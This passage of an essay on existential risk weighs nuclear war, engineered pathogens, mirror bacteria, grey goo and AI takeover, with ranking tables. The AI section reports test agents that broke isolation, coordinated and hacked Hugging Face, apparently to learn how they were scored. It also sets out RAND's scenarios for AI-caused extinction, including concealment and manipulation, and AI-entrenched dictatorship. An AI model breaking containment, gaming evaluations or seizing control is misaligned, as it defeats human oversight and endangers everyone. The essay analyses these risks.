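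The amount of soot is also disputed. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts the famine estimates with other modelling that produces less soot. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which examines what people could eat after the largest of these wars, lists among the main uncertainties the number of cities hit, the amount of smoke, the share that reaches the upper atmosphere, and how far industry and trade would keep working. Large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 support part of the theory. Sunlight heated their smoke, which rose high into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. But those fires produced at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the amount for the smallest war in the table.

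Even if the highest figures are right, about a billion people would still have food two years after the largest war. The war would be by far the worst disaster in history, but it would not by itself end humanity. The loss would be permanent only if something also went wrong among the survivors.

### Could the survivors stay alive?

In research for the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez looked at whether a collapse of civilisation would lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation. She defines a collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's government, industrial farming, water, power, transport and telecommunications at the same time, for more than six months. She considered three disasters:

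- Half of humanity dies, for instance in a pandemic, but the infrastructure and the climate are unharmed. She thinks extinction is "exceedingly unlikely".
- A nuclear war followed by a nuclear winter kills 90% of people and leaves 800 million. She thinks extinction is "very unlikely".
- A war with both nuclear and biological weapons kills 99.99% of people and leaves 800,000. She thinks extinction is "fairly unlikely".

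Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people are left.

Survivors would first need food. Rodriguez estimates that the goods left in shops and warehouses would keep billions of people alive for several months to a year. She expects people to fight over these supplies until far fewer people were left, and what remained might then last them a decade or more. Meanwhile, they would have to learn to live without industry. The Earth could support perhaps 10 million hunter-gatherers, or as many as three billion people with advanced traditional farming and a mostly vegetarian diet.

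People who had to learn survival skills quickly have sometimes failed. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition, stranded in the Arctic, slowly died in a region where the Inuit had hunted successfully for thousands of years. Rodriguez replies that survivors of a modern collapse would have knives, lighters, plastic sheets and libraries. She found that a popular survival handbook contained almost all the information that several such expeditions had lacked. This isn't very reassuring, because reading about a technique is much easier than mastering it while hungry. Her better argument is that between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. Even if only a small share of them kept their land and tools, more than 50 million people could farm without having to learn how.

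A nuclear winter would make their skills less useful, because most crops would fail across the Northern Hemisphere, though parts of the Southern Hemisphere would cool less. Fallout would also be uneven. An older estimate is that a 10,000-megaton war would spread lethal fallout over about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land. Today's American and Russian arsenals have about a quarter of that explosive power, so Rodriguez scales the area down to about 7.5%, assuming it is roughly proportional to megatonnage. Billions of people might live in that area, but many others would live outside it.

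This unevenness is central to her optimism. If each of *n* groups has a probability *q* of dying out, and their fates are independent, the probability that they all die out is *q*ⁿ. If eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about one in 3,000. Still with a 99% chance each, it is 45% for 80 groups of 100,000 and 92% for eight groups of a million. Rodriguez thinks 99% is far too pessimistic for groups of 100,000 or more.

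The calculation is reliable only if each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there is a 5% chance of something that would kill every group, such as a persistent pathogen or a much longer winter than expected, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, whether there are eight groups or 8,000. Rodriguez says that her method underestimates the danger if the groups' fates are linked, and that one shock could more plausibly kill everyone if the survivors all lived in one small region.

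Survivors of a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere might well gather in the same few places. *No Place to Hide?*, a survey of which regions would best withstand various global catastrophes, found Australia resilient to the widest range of them but nowhere resilient to all. Even Australia would need continued international trade and cooperation. Isolation helps a country in some disasters but cuts it off from supplies in others, so a refuge from one disaster could be a poor place to face the next.

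### Could the population grow back?

A group can survive a famine and still be too small to last. The minimum viable population is the number needed to keep enough genetic diversity for a lasting recovery. In a smaller group, relatives have children together more often, so more children inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. Rodriguez puts the minimum at 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. A thousand people is about one in eight million of those alive today.

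Falling below the minimum makes extinction more likely but not certain. Rodriguez mentions that some 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their population still grew rapidly. This is better evidence about inbreeding than about survival, because the founders lived among much larger populations with working farms and towns.

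If 800,000 survivors lived in bands of ten, every band would be below the minimum and would have to find others. If the bands were spread evenly over the world's land, each would need to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. This estimate ignores seas and mountains and assumes that people want to be found. Fear of infection might keep them apart, but Rodriguez doubts that thousands of groups would all avoid contact for a generation. She says she spent about an hour on dispersal and five to ten hours on whether people could live without modern food, water and power. She calls the work a first step, and her conclusions should be treated as preliminary.

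Humanity could recover even if its population took thousands of years to regrow. If 800,000 survivors increased by 1% a year, the population would return to eight billion in about 925 years. At 0.1% a year, closer to the pace of most of history, it would take more than 9,000 years. But if some lasting change in the environment kept births below the number needed to replace each generation, even a large group of survivors would eventually die out, and the loss would be permanent.

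### Could industry return?

*How long until recovery after collapse?* divides the development of the modern world from early human societies into three stages. Hunter-gatherers took roughly 500 to 2,000 years to settle down to farming or herding, early farmers took about 2,500 years to build complex pre-industrial states, and those states took about 500 years to industrialise. On this basis, a complete restart would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500.

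The first of these figures is an indirect estimate from archaeological evidence of population declines, most of which took 100 to 500 years to reverse. It assumes that the length of a decline shows how long people needed to reach a more productive way of life. Survivors might also need much less time because they would have advantages that the first farmers lacked, such as domesticated crops, metal tools and the knowledge that electricity and vaccines are possible. Even 8,500 years would be short compared with the billion years for which the Earth may stay habitable, so the delay would reduce humanity's potential only slightly, and whether industry would return at all matters far more.

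People in several parts of the world independently invented farming once the climate had settled after the last ice age, which suggests that survivors of a catastrophe would reinvent it if they lost it. Industrialisation is harder to judge because it began only once, in Britain. It may have needed an unusual combination of circumstances, but it also spread too quickly for any other region to industrialise independently, so the single case is weak evidence of how likely a second would be.

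Survivors might also lack the raw materials to rebuild. Bostrom worries that people have already used the coal, oil and ores that a simple society could most easily reach, so redeveloping modern technology could be harder than developing it the first time. He adds that surviving records of how the technology worked could make the task easier.

Most of the iron and copper that people have mined still exists in buildings, vehicles, cables and rubbish dumps, and survivors of a catastrophe could often recover it with less work than smelting ore takes. Fuel would be harder to replace, because the coal and oil that people have burned are gone and miners generally take the easiest deposits first. Some coal still lies near the surface, for instance in Germany, but the rest tends to be harder to dig with hand tools. Survivors could make iron with charcoal and get power from rivers, as people did before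 the age of coal. It is uncertain whether this could support a full industrial economy, because charcoal needs large forests and good dam sites are limited.

The lack of easily extracted fuel therefore seems likely to make recovery slower and perhaps poorer, but recovery may still be possible. Every decade of mining makes the problem worse. Bostrom thought permanent stagnation was much less likely than sudden extinction, though he gave no separate probability for either.

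People who disagree about the odds of recovery also disagree about what to do. According to *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, some would make it a top priority to prevent a collapse or prepare to recover from one. Others think humanity would very probably recover anyway, so they would rather work on preventing extinction or dystopia.

### What past disasters can show

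History gives some support to the optimists. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people within a few years, and the population recovered over the following centuries. The First World War killed about 20 million people and the Second about 75 million, roughly 1% and 3% of the world's population at the time. Farming, government and industry continued in much of the world throughout both wars, and the world's population soon passed its prewar level.

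None of these disasters shows what would happen if the whole world collapsed at once. After a regional collapse, survivors could move to places that had escaped, trade with them or copy their methods. Today's economies depend on one another so closely that they form something like a single global civilisation. Countries can more easily relieve each other's shortages, which may make a general collapse less likely. But if one happened, there might be no intact society left to help with rebuilding. Recovery from the loss of 3% of the world's people is also poor evidence that humanity could recover from losing 90%.

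The historical record is also biased because only survivors can look back. If 1,000 planets each had a species like ours, and plagues and volcanoes wiped out 990 of those species, historians on the remaining ten planets would all find an unbroken record of survival. Historians on the surviving planets would find the same record if only ten species had died out, so it cannot show whether the odds of survival were 1% or 99%. Bostrom uses this kind of reasoning to warn against concluding that humans are hard to wipe out because their ancestors survived.

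His warning applies to extinction more than to lesser disasters, because a disaster that kills 90% of humanity leaves people to record it. If such events had been common in the past few thousand years, there should be signs of them on every continent. The absence of those signs is modest evidence that older kinds of plagues, droughts and wars rarely come close to killing everyone, but we can infer almost nothing from it about weapons and organisms that did not exist then.

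### How one catastrophe can lead to another

A catastrophe that humanity could recover from may still make an existential one more likely, because the survivors would face the next danger with weaker defences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if people would have survived either one alone. Their small-scale example is the 1977 runway collision between two aircraft in Tenerife, the worst accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack had closed another airport, and planes diverted to Tenerife blocked the usual route to the runway.

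The earlier formula shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that after a nuclear war the chance of an outbreak of the engineered virus is still 10%, but hospitals and governments are so weak that the chance of its becoming global rises from 20% to 60%. Suppose also that the chance of a global outbreak causing extinction rises from 5% to 20%, because fewer people are left. The chance of extinction from the virus is then 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.012, twelve times what it was before the war.

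Smaller disasters can do some of the same harm. A regional war may not threaten humanity directly, but it can destroy the trust countries need to control a pandemic or limit dangerous weapons. ÓhÉigeartaigh doubts that nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage would plausibly cause extinction by themselves, but argues that a civilisation that avoids them or handles them well would be better prepared for threats that could.

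Recovery would also bring back some of the old dangers, because people who regained modern industry could again build nuclear weapons and engineer viruses. If living through this stage of technology carried a 10% chance of existential catastrophe each time, going through it twice would carry a total chance of 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The second attempt might be safer if people remembered why the earlier civilisation fell, or more dangerous if centuries of hardship had left them less willing to cooperate or under crueller governments.

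## Which new technologies could cause permanent harm?

Nuclear weapons, engineered organisms, self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence appear on almost every list of technologies that might end humanity or ruin its future. We know much more about some of these than others. Governments have had nuclear weapons for eight decades, but nobody has yet built a bacterium-sized machine that copies itself or an AI that could take over the world. For each, we can ask whether it could reach everyone, whether any survivors could recover, and how strong the evidence is for those answers.

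A technology can do permanent harm without reaching everyone if it ruins what the survivors need to rebuild. An AI might also remain active and stop them from rebuilding. Where the evidence is weak, the right answer may be that nobody knows, which does not mean the danger is small.

### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear war could starve people in countries that no missile hit, but it is very unlikely to kill everyone. In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether a hostile AI could exterminate humanity. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team supposed that an AI could launch the entire world stockpile, more than 12,000 warheads in nine countries, and still expected some people to survive. Humans are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to hit them all. Burning the places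 with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

The comparison with the asteroid offers limited reassurance, because that impact probably did much to wipe out three-quarters of all species, and a nuclear war could do far less damage and still be appalling. The famine modelling is better evidence that humanity would survive, because about a billion people still have food even in the largest war it covers. However, that war uses little more than a third of the stockpile.

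If some people survive, the loss is permanent only if industry never returns or a second disaster kills the weakened survivors. The RAND team examined neither possibility because they were interested only in extinction. Bostrom left open whether people living in stone-age conditions would be any harder to wipe out than other animals. Rodriguez's work on scattered survivors suggests they would be harder to wipe out, though she considers the work preliminary.

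The answer also depends on the size of the arsenals. There were more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, about six times as many as now, and governments could build more. Bostrom noted in 2002 that the world had about two thousand tons of plutonium, some ten times the amount in its warheads. Still, the evidence on nuclear war is much better than on any of the other technologies. Physicists have studied more than two thousand test explosions, and doctors followed the survivors of two bombed cities for decades. It is uncertain how much soot a war would produce and how people would behave afterwards.

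### Engineered pathogens

A pathogen copies itself, so a small release could in principle reach billions of people. Killing all of them would be much harder. Vermeer notes in Scientific American that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Based on Rodriguez's estimate of how few survivors would make extinction likely, a disease would have to kill between 99.999% and 99.9999% of the population. The last people would also be the hardest to infect, because they live on remote islands, work at polar stations, or isolate themselves as soon as they hear of the outbreak.

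Natural diseases have never come close to causing permanent harm to humanity as a whole. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. The worst known case is the series of epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas, which by one estimate killed 90% of the Indigenous population. Those deaths were caused by several diseases together, among people with no previous exposure to any of them.

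An engineered disease might be worse than a natural one because a designer could combine features that rarely occur together in nature. Bostrom worried about a "doomsday virus" that spreads silently for a long time and then kills nearly everyone it has infected. He cited Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The accident is good evidence that laboratory changes can make a virus much deadlier and weaken a vaccine's protection, but it doesn't show that such a virus could spread to every mouse in the world.

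The RAND team was sceptical at first but came to see pandemics as a plausible extinction threat. They thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality close to 100% and spread it rapidly around the world. Their main doubt was whether an attacker could infect, or otherwise kill, communities that isolated themselves. Because of such communities, extinction by accident is much less likely than extinction caused by somebody who wants it and keeps trying. Such people are rare, but they have existed. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with near-apocalyptic beliefs, tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and killed people with nerve gas in the 1990s.

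Experts disagree widely about the probability of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), called human extinction from an engineered organism extremely unlikely but did not rule it out. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at one in thirty over the next century, which the philosopher David Thorstad considers much too high. No data could settle the disagreement, because the probability depends on what future laboratories will be able to do and who will want to misuse them.

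A pandemic would leave farmland, machines, libraries and the climate intact, so its survivors would have a better start than survivors of a nuclear winter. Humanity could probably recover from even a dreadful pandemic, unless it killed almost literally everyone.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create bacteria from mirror-image molecules (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life uses left-handed amino acids for its proteins and right-handed building blocks for its DNA. Mirror bacteria, which do not currently exist, would use the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce them, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once,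 but scientists might eventually be able to.

Immune systems identify microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to mirror bacteria or miss them altogether. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and healthy people normally clear them without noticing. If the immune system failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply until they killed their host. This might happen in an unusually wide range of species, including people, livestock and crops. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria would also be unable to infect mirror bacteria, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them.

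If all this is right, mirror bacteria would be more dangerous than an ordinary pandemic because they would be so hard to hide from. A virus that needs human hosts tends to die out when it runs out of people to infect, so an island community can wait it out. Mirror bacteria might live indefinitely in soil and water and travel with animals. People who had sheltered successfully would eventually come out into a contaminated world where their crops might be dying too. Scattered groups of survivors would lose most of the advantage Rodriguez's calculation gives them, because the same organism would threaten them all.

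Nobody could be sure of reversing a release of mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues expect that mirror antibiotics and resistant crops would protect some people and places, but nobody could use them throughout the world's ecosystems. Scientists could design the bacteria to depend on a nutrient that exists only in laboratories, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, or someone might deliberately remove it. Even a mirror bacterium that infected only a few species could do irreversible damage.

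This argument depends on several inferences, some better supported than others. Experiments show that immune systems respond poorly to individual mirror proteins, but nobody has observed how they respond to a living mirror cell, or whether such a cell could survive outdoors. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the biochemist Andrew Ellington dissented, arguing that mirror bacteria would compete badly with natural ones and not survive well. Supporters of the warning accept that the bacteria would start at a disadvantage because they could use fewer of the nutrients around them, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* also notes. But they think freedom from predators might outweigh this. British scientific advisers have added that the reversed structure might hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells, according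 to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (in Russian).

The debate since 2024 has not settled these questions. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a two-day workshop held in Washington in September 2025. One participant, Karl Thompson, observed that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat is lacking and that views on it vary. The participants did not try to reach a consensus, but they listed basic open questions, including how quickly an immune system would respond and whether natural predators could eat mirror organisms.

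The warning deserves more weight than most speculation about future technology because some of the people who gave it had hoped for years to create mirror life, and most were sceptical of the danger at first. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that mirror bacteria might be possible in 10 to 30 years and that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating them had stopped. By then, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Several American funders have since confirmed that they won't pay for attempts to make it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

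In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND report, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) start from the scientists' assessment, so they add little to the evidence that mirror life would be dangerous. They argue that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, with few reliable warning signs beforehand, so governments can't wait to see how harmful the first mirror organism is before setting rules. This would be true even if the chance of disaster were fairly small. Giving up mirror bacteria would also sacrifice little, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them.

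### Self-replicating nanotechnology

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described a similar danger from machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He expected that people would one day build things atom by atom, using molecular machines that could also copy themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, a single machine would become more than 68 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. Drexler calculated that the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they did not run out of raw materials. Machines that could feed on living things would have plenty, and he warned that they might spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. This became known as the grey goo problem.

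The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out physical limits. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, examined some of them in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), where "ecophagy" means eating the environment. Breaking up living matter and building machines from it releases heat, and faster replication releases it faster. Freitas estimated that replicators would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they warmed the Earth by only about 4°C, which he took to be close to the smallest rise that people would notice at once. Replicators that worked in days would release enough heat to be detected. This makes a surprise less likely, but people would still have to stop the machines, and 20 months is not long to develop a defence from nothing.

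Chris Phoenix and Drexler later argued in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004) that molecular manufacturing would not need free-living replicators. A nanofactory could hold its molecular machines in fixed positions, supply them with purified chemicals and control what they build. The machines could not move about, feed on natural materials or evolve, so they could not spread out of control. Making grey goo would mean solving many difficult problems that no useful product requires, and Phoenix and Drexler recommended a ban on anything like it.

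They were more worried about weapons. Cheap, rapid production would help anyone who wanted a large arsenal, and governments have much better reasons to pay for weapons than for grey goo. Bostrom had already ranked deliberate misuse well above accidents. He cited an argument that rivals with this technology would have stronger reasons than nuclear rivals to keep building weapons and to strike first. Such a war could be far larger than a nuclear war, and self-replicating weapons might leave no refuge. He also warned that military pressure could bring back the risk of accidents, as it did when the superpowers kept nuclear missiles ready to launch within minutes.

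Four decades after Drexler's book, nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler, and the evidence for grey goo still consists of calculations about hypothetical machines. Mirror bacteria now look like a more realistic version of grey goo than any proposed machine. They too would copy themselves, as natural bacteria already do, and spread with few natural enemies.

### AI that escapes human control

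Bostrom describes how a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, might kill everyone without any hostility toward people. In his example, people ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine has treated a means to an end as the only thing that matters. He assumes that its intellectual advantage would be large enough to make this possible, for example by letting it invent new technology.

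A hostile and capable AI would differ from every other hazard in this section because it could act against recovery. It could watch for survivors, respond to what they did and keep attacking, whereas a virus doesn't pursue the people it missed and a nuclear winter ends whether or not anyone is rebuilding. Suppose 800 groups are in hiding, and each year the AI has a 10% chance of finding and killing any given group. After 50 years, about four groups would be left on average. After 100 years, the chance that even one was left would be only about 2%. This undermines the main reason for optimism about scattered survivors, which is that at least one group is likely to survive.

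Such an AI wouldn't need to kill anyone to do permanent harm. If it controlled the world's armies, factories and communications, it could let people live and simply stop them from taking power back. It would also have no deadline. People who had lost control for good would have lost it whether the AI then treated them well or badly, although some might question whether being treated well would count as a catastrophe. (Human control might also slip away gradually, without any hostile act.)

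The RAND study is the most detailed attempt to test the extinction part of this argument. Vermeer, working with an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the team's hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They chose three familiar dangers for the AI to exploit.

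- With nuclear weapons they thought it would probably fail, for the reasons already given.
- With engineered pathogens they thought it might succeed, if it could also reach the communities that isolated themselves.
- Through the climate it would fail if it only accelerated ordinary global warming, because people could move towards the poles. But there are industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual production of plastic, could leave no habitable place on Earth.

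In the climate scenario nobody could escape or recover, since the heat would reach everyone and outlast any shelter. But the AI would need to keep an enormous chemical industry running and hide it from international monitoring. None of the scenarios could happen by accident. The team concluded that an AI would need four things for any of its plans to work: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to conceal its actions, and the ability to carry on without human support.

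The most serious obstacle to an AI wiping out humanity is that it would have to keep running without people. AI systems depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews, all of which depend on people. An AI that killed most of humanity too early would also destroy what kept it running. My calculation about hidden groups assumes that an AI could search for a century with nobody to repair its machines, which no existing system could do. An AI could wait until robots had taken over this work, but then people would have longer to notice what was happening.

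RAND's list of dangers is also short. Many people who fear AI expect a superintelligence to invent weapons that nobody has thought of, and we can't learn much about those from a study of known weapons. But an argument that relies on unknown inventions is almost impossible to test. The study is therefore most useful for judging how hard it would be to cause extinction with tools people already understand. It doesn't cover the possibility that people survive but permanently lose control.

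In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is like electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and institutions adopt new things slowly. They reject the picture of AI as a rival species. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power. A machine may be very good at solving problems and still have little influence over the world, because people decide what it may control. They doubt that anyone would put a system in charge of something important before it had worked reliably in less important settings. On this view, a machine liable to convert the solar system into computing hardware would reveal its defects long before it had the power to do so. In the meantime, people could limit its access, monitor what it does and switch it off.

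This is a good reply to stories in which one machine suddenly becomes all-powerful, but it assumes that people will give out power cautiously and that systems won't take power they weren't given. Both assumptions have looked weaker since July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out a series of actions towards a goal) that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but an investigation the following month by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them.

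No person had ordered the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then contained them. The incident shows three things that were previously conjecture: a leading company can lose control of its systems for a time, large numbers of agents can work together in ways nobody intended, and the victim may notice before the developer does.

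The incident does not show that AI could take permanent control. The agents met at most one of RAND's four requirements, since they stayed hidden for several days, whether or not they meant to. They had no apparent aim of harming humanity, had broken into computers rather than seized weapons or factories, and still depended on people and machines they did not control. The harm was real but recoverable. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that this is how a normal technology fails, with a limited accident that gives its makers a chance to improve it. Their critics could answer that more capable agents might leave no such chance. The incident can't settle their disagreement, which is about how much more capable future systems will be than the ones that failed.

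I think the argument about recovery is sound, but it is uncertain whether anybody will build an agent capable enough for it to apply. Such an agent would be the hardest of these dangers to recover from. The evidence that it could exist has grown stronger since 2025, but the evidence that it could survive without human help is still poor.

### How the rankings changed

Bostrom's 2002 ranking of sudden extinction risks began with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we may be living in, and badly programmed superintelligence. He meant the order as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim. In 2020, Ord gave numerical estimates for the following century, and in 2025 the RAND study examined which weapons a hostile AI could use to exterminate humanity.

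| Danger | Bostrom, 2002 | Ord, 2020 | RAND, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | 1st | No separate estimate | Not examined |
| Nuclear war | 2nd | 1 in 1,000 | Probably could not cause extinction |
| AI with the wrong goals | 4th | 1 in 10 | Assumed as the attacker |
| Engineered pathogens | 5th | 1 in 30 | Plausible, but very difficult |
| Accidental grey goo | 6th | No separate estimate | Not examined |

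The columns measure different things. Bostrom ranked causes of extinction, while Ord's figures also include catastrophes that people survive but can never recover from. RAND's team assumed that an AI was trying to kill everyone, so its findings are not probabilities. Bostrom also listed flawed superintelligence among the disasters that humanity outlives, so its fourth place in his extinction ranking understates how much AI worried him.

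Even allowing for this, AI has overtaken nanotechnology as a concern. In 2002 both were speculative, and Bostrom thought destructive nanobots would be considerably easier to make than a defence against them. Since then, progress towards molecular assemblers has been slow, while AI has advanced quickly. By 2020 neural networks had beaten the best human Go players and could write passable prose. Nanotechnology is now discussed mostly as something a superintelligence might invent. Bostrom had already considered this possibility in a scenario about an enhanced copy of a human mind.

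Nuclear war fell for different reasons. Bostrom included it because nobody could rule out that it would exterminate humanity, which is a low standard. Ord had to choose a number, and he estimated the existential risk from AI to be a hundred times as high as that from nuclear war. The difference comes largely from the chance that survivors of a nuclear war would recover, since few people think nuclear war itself is a hundred times less likely than an AI disaster. Engineered pathogens rose above nuclear war in Ord's estimates because biotechnology was becoming cheaper and more powerful, and because pathogens multiply by themselves. Mirror life appears in none of these lists, although Kalra and colleagues now consider its potential effects worse than those of pandemics or widespread war.

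These changes in ranking reflect expectations about which technologies will arrive more than evidence about what those technologies would do. Anyone who had prepared only for the risk Bostrom ranked first would have spent two decades preparing for machines that were never built. Ord's choice of AI as the top risk could prove wrong in the same way, although AI already exists and has escaped its developers' control on a small scale.

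The verdicts below concern permanent harm, and the confidence given is confidence in the verdict itself.

| Technology | Could it reach everyone? | Could survivors recover? | Evidence | Verdict and confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Famine could spread worldwide, but some people would almost certainly survive | Probably, though the return of industry is uncertain | Strong on the weapons, disputed on soot, weak on recovery | Probably recoverable; moderate confidence |
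| Engineered pathogens | Only if they also reached isolated communities | Probably, unless almost nobody was left | Good on past epidemics, weak on future designs | Usually recoverable, with a small chance of extinction; moderate to low confidence |
| Mirror bacteria | Possibly, through soil, water and animals | Perhaps not, if they persisted and killed crops | Experiments on molecules, none on living mirror cells | Possibly permanent; low confidence |
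| Accidental grey goo | In theory | No, if it consumed the biosphere | Calculations only, and useful factories would not need free-living replicators | Very unlikely to happen; moderate confidence |
| Nanotechnology weapons | Possibly | Unknown | Almost none | Possibly permanent, but not an immediate danger; low confidence |
| AI that escapes human control | Yes, if it were capable enough and could support itself | Probably not, because it could prevent recovery | Real but contained losses of control, none that lasted | Permanent if a lasting takeover happened; high confidence in that, low confidence about whether it will happen |

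## Can a catastrophe be existential without a sudden disaster?

Most definitions of existential catastrophe would include a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, even if nearly everyone survived. The clearest example would be a global regime that nobody could ever remove. People might also gradually lose control of their institutions through changes that each looked harmless or at least repairable. Neither has ever happened, so the argument that either could happen depends on what has kept governments in check so far and whether AI could remove those checks.

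### Why dictatorships have ended

Every dictatorship in history either has fallen or is still fairly young. Some ended because the ruler died and his successors wanted something different. Spain held free elections in 1977, two years after General Franco died. But a regime can outlive its founder. In North Korea, a father, his son and his grandson have ruled in turn since 1948.

Revolts tend to succeed when soldiers and police stop obeying orders. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, and the security forces did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Romania that December the army changed sides within days, and soldiers shot the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, on Christmas Day. In Portugal in 1974 army officers overthrew the dictatorship themselves.

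Foreign armies ended some of the worst regimes. The Allies destroyed Nazi Germany in 1945, and Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979, after less than four years of mass killing. Other countries can also weaken a dictatorship just by being richer and freer, because its subjects can compare their lives with their neighbours' and try to leave.

Bostrom classes a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as endurable but doesn't say what would end it. Even without new technology, a world regime would have no foreign enemies, and its subjects would have nowhere to go. It could end only through its rulers' deaths, a revolt or its own failures.

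### Could a world regime last for ever?

AI might make revolt much harder. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that rulers have always depended on human soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to cooperate or stage a coup. If AI systems could watch the population, run government offices and control armed drones, a ruler would need far fewer people and would depend less on soldiers who might refuse to attack a crowd that includes their relatives.

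Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, note that AI surveillance could help catch someone engineering a pandemic, but could also help a totalitarian regime identify exactly whom to repress. A government trying to prevent extinction might therefore build the tools of a permanent dictatorship.

The death of a ruler might matter less as well. A regime could train AI systems to carry out its founder's wishes, store copies in many places and have the copies check one another for changes. The police would then still follow the old instructions even if the founder's successors wanted reform. This is speculative, since nobody knows how to make an AI system keep the same aims for decades, let alone centuries.

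AI would also give a regime new ways to fall. If machines did the work of the army, a few conspirators who gained control of them could take over without winning over any soldiers. One fault in a widely copied system might disable the police everywhere at once. And a regime without rivals would have no successful neighbour to imitate when its policies failed.

Nobody could observe that a regime was permanent. If a regime has the same chance *h* of falling every year, the chance that it lasts *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. If *h* is 1%, the regime has an even chance of lasting 69 years, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand. For an even chance of lasting a million years, *h* would have to be about one in 1.4 million.

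A regime is much more likely to last if it becomes steadily harder to overthrow. Suppose the chance that it falls starts at 1% a year but shrinks by a twentieth every year, as surveillance improves and the people who remember life before the regime die. The chance that it ever falls is then only about 18%, so the takeover would destroy most of the future's expected value.

The regime's survival would reveal little about which of these cases applied. A regime with a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling each year has a 95% chance of lasting its first 50 years, and one with a one-in-a-million chance is almost certain to last that long. People living under the regime would learn more by finding out whether the police still needed human officers and whether anyone could change the machines' instructions. Calling a regime permanent is therefore a forecast based on how it works. A lasting world dictatorship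 would be an existential catastrophe, but the evidence that anyone could establish one is weak, partly because nobody has yet conquered the world.

### Many small disasters

Permanent loss might also happen without a dictator. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause it. On the *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes it, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

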